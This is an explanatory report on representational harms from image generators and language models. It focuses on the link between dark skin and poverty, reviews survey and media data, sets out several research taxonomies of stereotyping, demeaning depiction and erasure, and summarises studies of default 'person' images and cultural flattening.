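# Representational harms from generative models: erasure, demeaning depiction and the link between dark skin and poverty

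## What representational harm is, and how pictures of poverty became racial

Representational harm is the harm a system does to a social group through the way it portrays that group. Researchers who study bias in machine learning use the term even when nobody loses a job or a loan. Image generators, which make pictures from written prompts, provide some of the plainest examples. When researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for the face of a poor person, the result was usually someone with dark skin, according to Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*. When they then asked for a "poor white person", almost all the faces still had dark skin.

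Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or opportunity from members of a group. The generator in this example did not do that, because nobody had applied for anything. *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, distinguished allocative harm from representational harm. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, brought the distinction to a larger audience in a keynote talk later that year. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports her example of an allocative harm, a bank whose software keeps rejecting women's mortgage applications. An auditor could count those rejections, compare them with the men's and estimate the losses they caused. Any harm from the generated faces can't be counted this way, because it depends on what viewers come to believe about the poor and about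 people with dark skin.

Crawford said representational harms occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of ...", whether or not anyone is denied a resource. One of her examples was Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, and used both representational and allocative harm as search terms because the two had dominated machine-learning work on harm since 2017. Before offering its own definition, *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) quotes a common one that covers portraying a group less favourably, demeaning it, or failing to recognise that it exists.

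One kind of harm can also lead to the other. Crawford's example was a 2013 study in which Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant may see such an advertisement and hire somebody else. Crawford held that the advertisements do harm even if no employer ever sees them. Someone could accept that the advertisements can affect hiring but doubt that they do harm otherwise. The link between dark skin and poverty is useful for examining both claims, because welfare depends partly on what voters think of the people who receive it.

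### What the models take in and put out

An image-text model is any model that links pictures and words. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an encoder. It turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and does not generate pictures or text. Its developers trained it on captioned pictures, adjusting it until a picture and its own caption produced similar lists, so anyone can now use it to score how well a phrase fits an image. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026), for instance, used CLIP to sort generated faces by gender, comparing each face with phrases such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" and taking the closer match.

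The image generator Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into numbers, then starts from random visual noise and removes it in steps (fifty in Ding and colleagues' set-up), using the numbers to guide each step. The starting noise changes each time, so the same prompt produces different people. According to *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025), version 1.5 used CLIP to convert the prompt, version 2.1 used an open-source counterpart called OpenCLIP, and the larger version XL uses both. An association that CLIP learned in training can therefore enter the generator through the converted prompt, before image generation begins.

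A vision-language model takes in a picture and text, and answers in text. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) shows such a model two faces edited from the same original photograph and asks which person appears more likely to have a higher income. The model answers A or B. A stereotype would show up as the model choosing one kind of face more often over many such pairs.

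Image generators face a particular problem because a picture has to show details that a sentence can leave out. "A poor person waited for the bus" doesn't describe the person's looks, but a colour photograph of the scene has to give any visible skin some colour. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) examines this problem in general. Any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture has to show, including the surface of the carpet and the direction of the light, and the generator fills the gaps. A prompt for a monkey cutting a cake, for example, implies a cutting instrument without naming one. Few people will care which knife the generator draws, but Hutchinson and colleagues warn that filling gaps in this way can also perpetuate social stereotypes.

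The generator fills in details the prompt leaves out, using patterns in its training data. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on about five billion pictures paired with text from the internet. The results can be lopsided even when the prompt contains no demographic words. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023), a policy brief on the Stable Diffusion tests, reports that "a person cleaning" produced only faces with stereotypically feminine features.

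Evidence of a stereotype comes from generating many images from the same prompt and comparing them with the results of a neutral prompt, meaning one that asks for a person without stating race, skin tone or status. A single dark-skinned face is not enough, since many poor people do have dark skin. In all three versions of Stable Diffusion that Wilson and colleagues tested, a prompt for someone "working class or poor" produced darker skin on average than a prompt for a person. Few researchers have studied such words. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) covers 36 papers and lists only five that examine skin tone in connection with traits such as "poor" or "pleasant". Occupations have received more attention.

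### Skin tone, race and colorism

Skin tone is the apparent colour of the skin in an image. Race is a social classification based partly on skin tone. Wilson and colleagues cite extensive research showing that skin tones vary widely within every racial group and that no tone belongs to one group alone. They measure the colour of generated skin but do not treat it as a proxy for race. A generated person has no ancestry or self-reported race, so anyone can record only the colour of the pixels and how viewers would classify the face.

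A change in people's economic position can change how they are racially classified, even when their skin color stays the same. *Racial Assumptions Color the Mental Representation of Social Class* (Lei and Bodenhausen, 2017) cites studies in which Americans became more likely to be classified as Black, by others and even by themselves, after events such as losing a job.

Colorism is unequal treatment by skin tone, within racial groups as well as between them. Wilson and colleagues cite research that links skin colour to health and economic outcomes, and a study in which people with yellower skin were more likely to experience discrimination, so lightness is not the only aspect of skin colour that matters. Counting generated people by race can miss colorism. If a generator drew rich and poor people from the same racial group but always made the poor ones darker, the count would show no difference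 between them. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, looked for this pattern in newer commercial generators and found lighter faces whenever the prompt described a high income.

### The poor in American news pictures

The association between poverty and Black people is much older than generative models, and the American press illustrated it in its pictures of the poor. Gilens (1996), in *Race and Poverty in America*, examined every story on poverty that *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News and World Report* published from 1988 to 1992. The 182 stories carried pictures of 635 poor people, and coders could determine the race of 560. Black people made up 62 percent of those 560, compared with 29 percent of the country's poor, which was already well above their share of the population. In a random sample of 50 network television news stories from the same years, 65.2 percent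 of the poor people whose race the coders could identify were Black.

The magazines also distorted which poor people readers saw, and did so more strongly for Black people than for others.

| Share of the poor who were | Census figures | Magazine pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 29% | 62% |
| Over 64 years old | 11% | 2% |
| In work (Black, working age) | 42% | 12% |
| In work (not Black, working age) | 54% | 27% |

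Survey respondents tend to sympathise most with the elderly poor and least with working-age adults without jobs. Only 13 elderly poor people appeared in the pictures, and two of them were Black. Journalists used "underclass" as a loose term tied to crime, drugs and long-term dependence on welfare. Six stories about the underclass pictured 36 poor people whose race the coders could identify, and all 36 were Black. The true share was 59 percent, even by a definition of the underclass that gives one of the highest Black shares. Six stories are a small sample, but the figures on work cover nearly 300 people and show the same pattern.

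Americans' beliefs about poverty matched the pictures. When a 1991 survey asked what percentage of the country's poor were Black, the median answer was 50. Gilens had no experiment showing that the pictures caused this belief, and the trend data are thin because each survey question was asked in only two years. The comparison between states is more persuasive. In Michigan and Pennsylvania, where Black people were 31 percent of the poor, residents put the national figure at 50 percent. In a group of six states that included Idaho and the Dakotas, Black people were only 1 percent of the poor, yet residents put the national figure at 47 percent. Few people in those six states could have formed that impression from the poor people they met.

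Among white respondents who thought that Black people made up more than half of the poor, 46 percent wanted to cut welfare spending, compared with 26 percent of those who put the share below a quarter. Controlling for income, ideology, party and several other factors barely changed the relationship, though Gilens grants that the correlation cannot establish whether the belief influences views on welfare or the other way around.

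News coverage still misrepresented who was poor two decades later. In a study by the media scholar Travis Dixon, white families made up 17 percent of the poor families shown but 66 percent of the poor population, according to Our Weekly's *Black Americans over-represented in media as victims of poverty* (2018). All seven poor families in Dixon's sample of CNN coverage were Black, as were all five in the *New York Times* sample, though these numbers are too small to draw firm conclusions about either outlet.

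### The poor person people imagine

Psychologists have since found a way to make such mental pictures visible. Jazmin Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues used it in *The Relationship Between Mental Representations of Welfare Recipients and Attitudes Toward Welfare* (2017). They blended the faces of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman into one base image, then laid visual distortion over it to make 800 slightly different faces, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Image of ‘Typical’ Welfare Recipient Linked With Racial Stereotypes*. Participants saw 400 pairs of faces and picked the one in each that looked more like a welfare recipient. The instructions never mentioned race. The researchers then combined the images into an average face for recipients and another for non-recipients.

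Other participants, who did not know what the two composites represented, rated the recipient's face as more African American, lazier, less competent and less human than the other. The researchers note that white, Black and Hispanic people actually received benefits in roughly equal proportions. In a final study, 229 people who believed the composites showed real welfare applicants were less willing to give food stamps or cash to the person in the recipient image. This shows, at least in a laboratory, the step Crawford described from how people are portrayed to what resources they receive. It is uncertain how much of the effect was due to race, because earlier raters had also found the recipient's face less likeable and less attractive.

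The word "welfare" can also call up race on its own in American politics. Lei and Bodenhausen therefore repeated the exercise with "poor", "middle income" and "rich", using 107 students picked for either high or low prejudice against the poor. A separate group rated how stereotypically Black each face looked on a scale from 1 to 6. The poor face scored 2.97, the middle-income face 2.20 and the rich face 2.06. All three scores were below the midpoint, so the students had imagined the poor person as more stereotypically Black than the others, but not as unmistakably Black.

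The two groups' poor faces received almost the same ratings for dark skin, 3.69 for the more prejudiced students and 3.57 for the less prejudiced. Their middle-income faces differed more, at 2.57 and 3.30. Students with little contempt for the poor imagined them about as dark as the others did, but imagined a smaller difference in skin tone between poor and middle-income people.

Earlier work had suggested that the association runs only from race to poverty. People asked to describe a Black person tended to think of poverty, but those asked to describe a poor person did not generally think of anyone Black. An image generator works in the second direction, from the word "poor" to a face. Lei and Bodenhausen's study may have found a different result because it asked people to choose between faces, while the earlier task asked for words, which can leave race out. Ding and colleagues have since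 built comparable composites from Stable Diffusion XL's portraits, and the homeless person's skin was three steps darker than the doctor's on a ten-step scale.

Other experiments have tested whether seeing a Black face brings poverty to mind. In one task described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants who were not Black saw a photograph of a Black or a white man and then guessed the meaning of a symbol. Guessing "poor" more often after the Black faces counted as a sign of an automatic link. The society also reports related research which found that white Americans who think of white people as poor are more likely to see welfare recipients as hardworking and to support welfare. That fits the idea that attitudes to welfare depend partly on who people picture receiving it.

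All of this evidence comes from the United States, where poverty and Blackness became linked through a particular history. In India, caste shapes ideas about who is poor, and people often infer caste from surname, occupation or place of origin, which correlate loosely at best with skin tone. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that what counts as "dark-skinned" also differs between Japan and South Africa.

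## How representational harms are classified

Most classifications of representational harm include three types. Stereotyping presents a trait as typical of a group's members and as a sign of belonging to the group. Demeaning depiction portrays a group as lower in status, less worthy of respect or less than human. Erasure leaves a group out, or shows it without the differences that matter to its members.

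Researchers disagree about what else belongs on the list and about whether the harm lies in the output itself or in its effect on the people who see it. If a generator's pictures of dark-skinned poor people are harmful in themselves, researchers can establish the harm by studying enough pictures, but establishing an effect on viewers requires studying the viewers too.

### When a skewed result counts as a harm

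Software that processes language often gives different results for different groups, and researchers have tended to call any such difference bias. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, a 2020 survey, Su Lin Blodgett and three co-authors urged them to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Blodgett then classified these harms in *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing* (2021), drawing on research on language and injustice.

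The dissertation first sets aside what it calls undesirable correlations, meaning any statistical link between a system's output and a social group. One measure it discusses gives each word *w* a gender bias score:

bias(w) = log [ p(w | f) / p(w | m) ]

Here p(w | f) is the probability that the word appears near female words such as "she" and "woman", and p(w | m) is the same for male words. A score of zero means that the word is equally likely near both. Counting every other score as bias assumes that words outside a short gendered list should have no statistical connection with gender. Blodgett thinks a correlation alone isn't enough to count as a harm, but that it is more likely to do harm if the system also works worse for some users or if the correlation matches a harmful association that people already hold. For instance, software that detects toxic comments scores text in African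 American Language as more toxic than other text, which fits a long history of treating that way of speaking as improper.

Blodgett points out that forcing a system to produce identical results for different groups can also do harm, while acknowledging the concern that any difference in results suggests the groups differ in a way that matters. For example, a developer might require a toxicity detector to give a sentence containing a slur the same score whichever group the sentence names. This rule ignores that people use the slur against one group in particular. Blodgett calls this harm alienation, "a denial of the relevance of socially meaningful categories". A generated summary of an atrocity that never names the victims' group would be another example.

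Blodgett's dissertation lists six representational harms: alienation, stereotyping, denigration and stigmatisation (close to what others call demeaning), erasure, poor quality of service for some groups, and damage to people's ability to take part in public life. As an example of the last, Blodgett describes an error that briefly stopped Facebook users from posting in Jinghpaw, a language of the Kachin minority in Myanmar. The error didn't portray anyone, so representational harm in this list covers much more than how people are portrayed.

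### Harms in labelled pictures

In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), Katzman, Wang and colleagues list four types of representational harm in image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to photographs: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying social groups. They hold that a tagging system does representational harm when it helps to reproduce a social hierarchy by casting some groups as inferior and confining them to lower positions. Such harm affects the standing of a whole group and therefore all its members.

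Some examples of stereotyping are errors, such as tagging female doctors as nurses. Others involve no error, as when a system tends to tag men by profession and women by appearance. Each tag may be correct, but together they suggest that work matters more for men and looks matter more for women. Similarly, a set of pictures of poor people can link dark skin with poverty even though nothing is wrong with any single picture of a dark-skinned poor person.

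Tags can demean a group indirectly. A system that labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" trivialises a tradition, and one that applies "beautiful" less often to one group implies that the group deserves less esteem. Katzman and colleagues illustrate erasure with a system that doesn't apply the tag "person" to people wearing hijabs. Another of their examples is a photograph of women suffragists marching that is tagged only "people", "walking" and "street". Those tags are accurate but omit why the women were marching.

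Reifying a social group means treating it as natural and fixed when its boundaries are contested and change over time. Software that sorts faces into male and female does this by treating gender as binary and visible in a face. Counting the Black and white faces that an image generator produces also requires assuming that race is visible in a face, so measuring one harm may contribute to another.

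Katzman and colleagues treat denial of self-identification separately. It occurs when a system assigns people to social groups without their involvement or consent. They regard it as a harm to individuals, though patterns in how it happens can cause all four group harms. An earlier version of their scheme counted it as a type of representational harm, and *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) used that version. The difference matters little for image generators, since an invented person has no identity to deny, but more for vision-language models, which people can use to judge photographs of real individuals.

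Reducing one of these harms can increase another. The simplest way to stop reifying groups is to remove every tag that names one, but this conflicts with the simplest way to stop erasing them, which is to include such tags and apply them correctly. Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends partly on what the system is for. A social media company might remove risky tags, while the makers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than an occasional wrong label.

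### How the harms feed one another

Shelby and colleagues collected 14 kinds of representational harm from their 172 sources, then reduced them to six: the four from image tagging, plus denial of self-identification and alienation. They credit alienation to Katzman's group and found nobody else in their review describing it, although Blodgett had already defined it in 2021. The suffragists' photograph is a clear case of alienation by Blodgett's definition, but the 2023 version of the tagging scheme puts it under erasure.

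Shelby and colleagues use "alienation" in two senses. As a representational harm, it means that a system fails to acknowledge why group membership matters, while as a harm of poor service it means a user's feeling of not belonging. Researchers could identify the first by inspecting the output, but they would have to ask users about the second. However, the review illustrates the first sense with a feeling, quoting an image-search user who said that missing representation "further promotes the idea that you don't belong".

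Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, sorted 43 existing tests of language software by which of five harms they measure: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and poor quality of service. They chose "disparagement" over "denigration" to avoid the metaphor of blackening someone's reputation. Mainly, they added an explanation of how the harms relate to one another.

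Dehumanising a group, or denying its humanity, is one way of disparaging it. Disparagement can target any group, since "[group] are the worst kind of people" is an insult whichever group is named. A stereotype must be well known within a culture, so changing the group's name in a stereotype usually produces a statement that isn't one. By this standard, the link between dark skin and poverty is a stereotype in the United States, but not necessarily elsewhere.

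Stereotyping and erasure can reinforce each other. If few pictures show the variety within a group, people form a simpler idea of it and then make pictures with less variety. Dev and colleagues also observe that a single insult can hurt someone at once, whereas stereotyping and erasure show up more clearly across many outputs. Their remedy for erasure does not depend on how common a group is. A system should be able to represent female surgeons because they exist, even if the United States has fewer of them than male surgeons. By the same reasoning, it should be able to represent poor white people whatever their share of the poor.

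### Words, act and effect

Corvi and colleagues, linguists and machine-learning researchers at Microsoft, argue that research on harm often confuses what a system does with what happens as a result. They separate the two using speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in a 1962 book. The theory starts from the idea that people do things by speaking, such as asking, promising or threatening.

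When a speaker asks "Can you pass the salt?", the words in their order are the locutionary act, and the request made with them is the illocutionary act. The direct linguistic consequence, called the illocutionary effect, is that the listener now faces a request. Anything that follows in the world is a perlocutionary effect. The words alone do not determine whether the listener passes the salt, passes the pepper or throws the salt.

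Many versions of speech act theory define an act by what the speaker intends, but software has no intentions. Corvi and colleagues therefore rely on uptake, which is how a human reader understands the output. A chatbot's sentence can then count as an insult if it follows the conventions by which people recognise insults.

Corvi and colleagues classify a representational harm as a perlocutionary effect, namely the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. Such a hierarchy gives some people or groups more power, status, resources and opportunities than others. They hold that the entrenchment happens when the system produces the output, though readers' beliefs or feelings may change then or later. Allocative harm has a parallel structure, except that the output enacts the hierarchy by influencing who gets what.

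An output that mentions a hierarchy entrenches it only if it also presents the ranking as right, offers a reason for it, encourages people to act on it, or redraws it, for instance by denying that one of the groups exists. A sentence saying that gay people may face discrimination at work brings a hierarchy to mind without entrenching it.

Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are three types of act that have this effect. Corvi and colleagues define them by the comparisons they make.

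- **Stereotyping** presents a group's members as similar to one another and different from other groups, and makes the trait a sign of authentic membership. "Gay men are not very masculine" implies that a masculine gay man is a less genuine example. The trait can be flattering, neutral or negative.
- **Demeaning** disempowers a group by presenting it as different, without making the trait a sign of membership. "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" stigmatises bisexual people, but being messed up is no test of who is bisexual.
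- **Erasure** flattens differences within a hierarchy, so that the hierarchy looks simpler or more uniform than it is. "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" removes one group from the range of sexualities.

They then divide the three acts into more specific patterns, drawn from several fields including linguistics, philosophy and psychology.

| Act | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
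| Stereotyping | Describes a group by a supposed trait | "All [social group] are [characteristic]" |
| Stereotyping | Prescribes the trait | "[Social group] should be [characteristic]" |
| Demeaning | Stigmatises a group for lacking success or popularity | "[Social group] are not that successful, are they?" |
| Demeaning | Reduces a group to an admirable quality | "[Social group] are so brave in the face of so much adversity" |
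| Demeaning | Likens a group to children, animals, diseases or objects | "[Social group] are such babies" |
| Demeaning | Treats someone as a poor example of the group | "They're not a real [social group member]" |
| Erasure | Merges two groups | "Aren't [social group 1] and [social group 2] basically the same?" |
| Erasure | Denies that some members exist | "I've never met any [characteristic] [social group]" |

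Under this classification, praise can be demeaning, so sympathetic pictures of the poor can demean them, as hostile ones can. Blaming victims for their circumstances counts as erasure because it spreads responsibility across everyone in the hierarchy. The statement "They're not a real [social group member]" fits poorly under demeaning because it questions whether someone is an authentic member, and demeaning acts by definition do not use authenticity. The boundary between stereotyping and demeaning is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest.

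Corvi and colleagues use the framework to revise earlier lists. They argue that reification is a consequence of stereotyping, demeaning and erasing acts, so it does not belong beside them. They reverse Katzman's order for denial of self-identification, treating it as a result of acts that assign people to groups. Reduced public participation is an effect in the world, so nobody could measure it from outputs alone. All five schemes include stereotyping and erasure, but they place other harms differently.

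| Harm | Blodgett | Katzman and colleagues | Shelby and colleagues | Dev and colleagues | Corvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning | Denigration and stigmatisation | Own type | Own type | Disparagement and dehumanisation | Own type |
| Alienation | Own type | Part of erasure | Own type | Not listed | Part of erasure |
| Reifying groups | Not listed | Own type | Own type | Not listed | Effect of an act |
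| Denying self-identification | Not listed | Individual harm | Own type | Not listed | Effect of an act |
| Poor quality of service | Own type | Not listed | Separate from representational harm | Own type | Separate from representational harm |

### Whether the harm is in the output or in the mind

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, surveyed existing definitions and found that nearly all describe observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. The exception was denial of self-identification. They argue that these definitions leave out the step between seeing a biased output and acting differently, in which people may believe what they see, reject it or weigh it against their own experience. A definition without this step cannot be used to distinguish an output that reflects inequality from one that makes it worse.

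Chien and Danks propose that representational harm consists of changes in how people mentally represent a group, including their beliefs, judgements and feelings, when those changes could harm an individual. They treat later behaviour as evidence of the harm rather than the harm itself. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rates an applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant loses nothing material, but if the rating leads them to think less of themselves, Chien and Danks would count that as a representational harm.

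Psychologists already have questionnaires to measure many of these changes. Chien and Danks suggest the Decision Regret Scale for people who consider fewer options than they otherwise would, and the Social Phobia Inventory for those who become anxious about confirming a stereotype. In a case study, a user asks ChatGPT to name famous soccer stars and receives only men. The men were famous and the answer did not mention women, but it might still make some women less inclined to pursue the sport. The case study does not measure whether this happened.

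Measuring changes in people's minds would be difficult. Researchers would have to question people before and after they used the system, and perhaps follow them for years. Constant surveys would annoy users, and questions about their identity would raise privacy concerns. Chien and Danks accept that researchers will often have to infer these changes from behaviour. Such studies might look much like the ones Chien and Danks criticise, though researchers would interpret the results differently.

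Corvi and colleagues reply that the two schemes complement each other, because their own lists what systems do and Chien and Danks's lists perlocutionary effects. This is a good answer as far as the lists are concerned, since one could use Corvi's patterns to find stereotyping outputs and Chien and Danks's questionnaires to find out how those outputs affect readers.

Corvi and colleagues differ from Chien and Danks on what makes an output harmful. Suppose a reader understands a stereotype, finds it ridiculous and forgets it. Corvi and colleagues would say that the output entrenched a hierarchy when the system produced it, while Chien and Danks would say that this reader was not harmed. Corvi and colleagues describe entrenchment as an impact on the real world, but because they say it happens when the output is produced, it is hard to see what observation could show that a stereotyping output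 had failed to entrench anything. Chien and Danks treat harm as something that evidence could confirm or refute, but a developer may have to release the system before that evidence is available.

### The "poor person" case under each scheme

Under Blodgett's classification, a generator's tendency to draw poor people with dark skin would first count as an undesirable correlation. It becomes a plausible harm because it matches an existing association, which Gilens found correlated with support for welfare cuts. The harm would be stereotyping, because the generator attributes a physical characteristic to a social group.

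Under the scheme of Katzman and colleagues, the pattern would also count as erasure, because a generator that draws dark skin even for a "poor white person" fails to show a group the user named. The pattern is arguably demeaning too, since people look down on the poor and the pictures tie dark-skinned people to that low status. That argument depends on how viewers regard poverty, so it is weaker than the argument for stereotyping.

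Dev and colleagues would expect the stereotyping and the erasure to reinforce each other. Pictures that omit light-skinned poor people make poverty look like a condition of dark-skinned people, and anyone who believes that won't notice who is missing. Alienation, which Shelby and colleagues list separately, is more likely to come from an attempt to fix the problem. If a developer made every skin tone equally common in pictures of poor people, the pictures would hide that poverty affects some groups more than others.

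Applying the definition from Corvi and colleagues means first deciding which group the pictures stereotype. If it is the poor, dark skin is the trait, and it looks like a sign of membership because it persists even when the prompt says "white". If the group is dark-skinned people, poverty is the trait. The generator's pictures of poor people are direct evidence only for the first reading. They show how many of the poor have dark skin, which is different from how many dark-skinned people are poor. Bayes' rule connects the two:

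P(poor | dark skin) = P(dark skin | poor) × P(poor) / P(dark skin)

A generator could draw nearly every poor person with dark skin and still draw most dark-skinned people as comfortably off, if it drew few poor people overall. To test whether it draws most dark-skinned people as poor, a researcher would have to start from skin tone and look for signs of poverty. Viewers may not distinguish between these patterns, and someone who has seen many pictures of dark-skinned poor people might come to expect a dark-skinned stranger to be poor.

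Chien and Danks would withhold judgement until somebody had studied viewers. They also deny that a negative association is always wrong. A system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy accurately, and that information could help governments design better policy. By the same reasoning, pictures that showed the true racial make-up of the poor might be acceptable, even if unwelcome. That defence would not cover a generator that draws dark skin when asked for a white person.

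Chien and Danks also doubt that a developer can cancel a stereotype by adding opposite examples. Replacing a male criminal in a story with a woman does not remove the association between men and crime, and it may produce an unrealistic picture of female criminals. They would compare outputs with a moral baseline, the representation each group is entitled to, rather than with the status quo. If a request for a computer scientist produces only white or Asian men, changing the mix takes a benefit away from men, but they were not entitled to appear in every picture.

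### What single outputs cannot show

Suppose a generator produces a picture of a dark-skinned man in a torn coat. The picture amounts to something like "this poor man has dark skin", which is not a general claim. Under Corvi's scheme, it may bring a hierarchy to mind, but it does not present that hierarchy as right or give a reason for it. The same is true of each further picture, and a reviewer could approve a hundred of them one at a time without noticing that every man shown had dark skin.

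A single sentence can stereotype because language has words such as "all" and "most", which a portrait lacks. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only language and looks for single occurrences of a behaviour. They suggest that it could also treat generated images as acts, and that extending it to distributions of outputs would mean analysing propositions instead of utterances. On that approach, a large set of pictures could convey that poor people are dark-skinned even though no single picture does. The researchers leave the details to future work.

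Katzman and colleagues sort existing tests of image tagging into five types, most of which have a counterpart for image generators.

- **Incidence-based** tests look for outputs that someone has identified in advance as unacceptable. They would miss the poverty association, since a dark-skinned poor person is a perfectly acceptable picture.
- **Distribution-based** tests compare how often groups or traits appear. One version compares the output with the training data, on the view that a system should not make existing differences larger.
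- **Performance-based** tests ask whether the system works equally well for each group, for example whether "poor white person" produces what the user asked for as often as "poor Black person" does.
- **Perturbation-based** tests change one thing, such as a single word in the prompt, and see what else changes.
- **Internals-based** tests examine the numbers inside the model for traces of the association.

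Katzman and colleagues show that each family of tests can provide evidence about any of their four harms, so the choice of test does not reveal which harm a researcher has in mind. A distribution-based test might find that 80 percent of the poor people a generator depicts have dark skin. Deciding whether this is stereotyping, erasure or an accurate reflection of some population requires a definition of the harm, such as Corvi's, and some knowledge of the society in which people will see the pictures.

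Most users also see only a small part of a system's output, so they may not notice that it is skewed. Suppose a generator drew Black people in 62 percent of its pictures of the poor, the share that Gilens found in American news magazines. If each picture were independent, a user who asked for four would get four Black people about 15 percent of the time (0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15). At 29 percent, the Black share of the country's poor at the time, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time. Most users of the skewed generator would therefore see a mixed set and have little reason to suspect a skew, but across millions of requests, the public would still receive pictures in which 62 percent of the poor were Black. Blodgett separates a stereotype's effect on one user from its effect on society once a system has produced a great deal of material.

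## Erasure and demeaning depiction in generated text and images

Erasure becomes visible when someone prompts a model for "a person" hundreds of times and counts how often each group appears. It is hard to see in a single image because nothing there indicates who is missing.

### Who appears when a prompt says only "a person"

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, ran an early version of this test on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts. The base prompt asked for "a front-facing photo of a person", and the others specified a gender, one of six continents or one of 27 countries. They then used CLIP to score how similar the pictures were, from near 0 for two pictures with little in common to near 1 for two that are very alike. They compared every picture from one prompt with every picture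 from another and averaged the 2,500 scores.

The pictures of "a person" had a similarity score of 0.64 with pictures of a man, 0.59 with pictures of a woman and 0.41 with pictures of a person of nonbinary gender. The gaps between countries were wider. "A person" scored 0.77 with a person from the United States and 0.74 with one from Australia, but only 0.34 with one from Ethiopia and 0.31 with one from Papua New Guinea. Ghosh and Caliskan saw light skin in the pictures of "a person" and dark skin in the pictures that scored lowest. Pictures of someone from Oceania also looked like the generator's Australians and New Zealanders and very little like its Papua New Guineans, which they regard as erasing the region's Indigenous peoples.

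Ghosh and Caliskan describe the default person as a light-skinned Western man. Their figures support "Western" better than "man", since the scores for men and women differ by only 0.05. An average similarity score also doesn't show how many of the 50 people had light skin. CLIP has its own biases too. Ghosh and Caliskan defend using it by arguing that Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP, but version 2.1 processed prompts with OpenCLIP, according to Wilson and colleagues.

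In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two newer image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in late January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each generator with the default settings, producing 3,200 pictures. Software estimated the race, gender and age of each face, and a separate procedure measured skin colour after correcting for the lighting.

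| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Labelled Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Labelled female | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |
| Average Monk skin tone for "a person" | 5.14 | 3.52 |

White people are a majority in the United States, but they make up far less than 96 percent of its population and an even smaller share of the world's. If each picture independently had a 96.4 percent chance of showing a white person, a user who asked for twenty pictures of people would have a roughly even chance of seeing only white people (0.964²⁰ ≈ 0.48).

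The wording of the prompt greatly affected the gender of the people drawn but hardly affected their race. GPT Image drew men 99.2 percent of the time for "a human being" and 27.5 percent of the time for "someone". Gemini drew mostly women whatever the wording. The two systems had opposite defaults for gender but the same default for race. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an older bias towards men, but could not check this without access to the inside of either system.

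The race labels need some caution because they don't always match the measured skin tones. Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged 5.14 on the Monk scale, near the middle of its ten steps, yet the software labelled nearly all of Gemini's people white. Many viewers might not call some of those faces white. Make-up could explain part of the mismatch, since the generators often gave women blush and warm-toned cosmetics, which affect the colour measurement. The evidence against GPT Image is stronger because the labels and the skin measurements agree. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, over 90 percent of its pictures of "a person" fell into the two lightest types and none into the two darkest.

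Language models also have defaults, even though a story can leave out a character's looks. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund generated stories in Swedish and English and found that the models often treated dominant identities as the default.

### Flattening a culture into a more familiar one

An image generator can depict a group but leave out what makes it recognisable. Counting faces would not reveal this, and most outsiders would not notice it, so researchers have asked people who know the culture. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) recruited 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. The participants suggested subjects in a first focus group and a survey, and the researchers turned these into 120 prompts for four image generators. In a second focus group, each participant reviewed four pictures for each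 of four or five prompts.

The generators failed completely on some subjects. They could imitate Monet and Picasso but not Sadequain, a famous Pakistani painter. For "Heer Ranjha", the story of two lovers from rural Punjab, they produced pictures with no woman, only a man whom one participant compared to a North Indian monarch.

Other images replaced a less powerful culture with a more powerful one. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. Within South Asia, the default was India. A prompt for "Bangladeshi Language Day", which celebrates Bengali, produced Hindi text. Indian participants noticed that prompts about India produced upper-caste, North Indian subjects. The hierarchy therefore has several levels, and a test that looked only for Western features would miss the defaults to India and to upper-caste North Indians.

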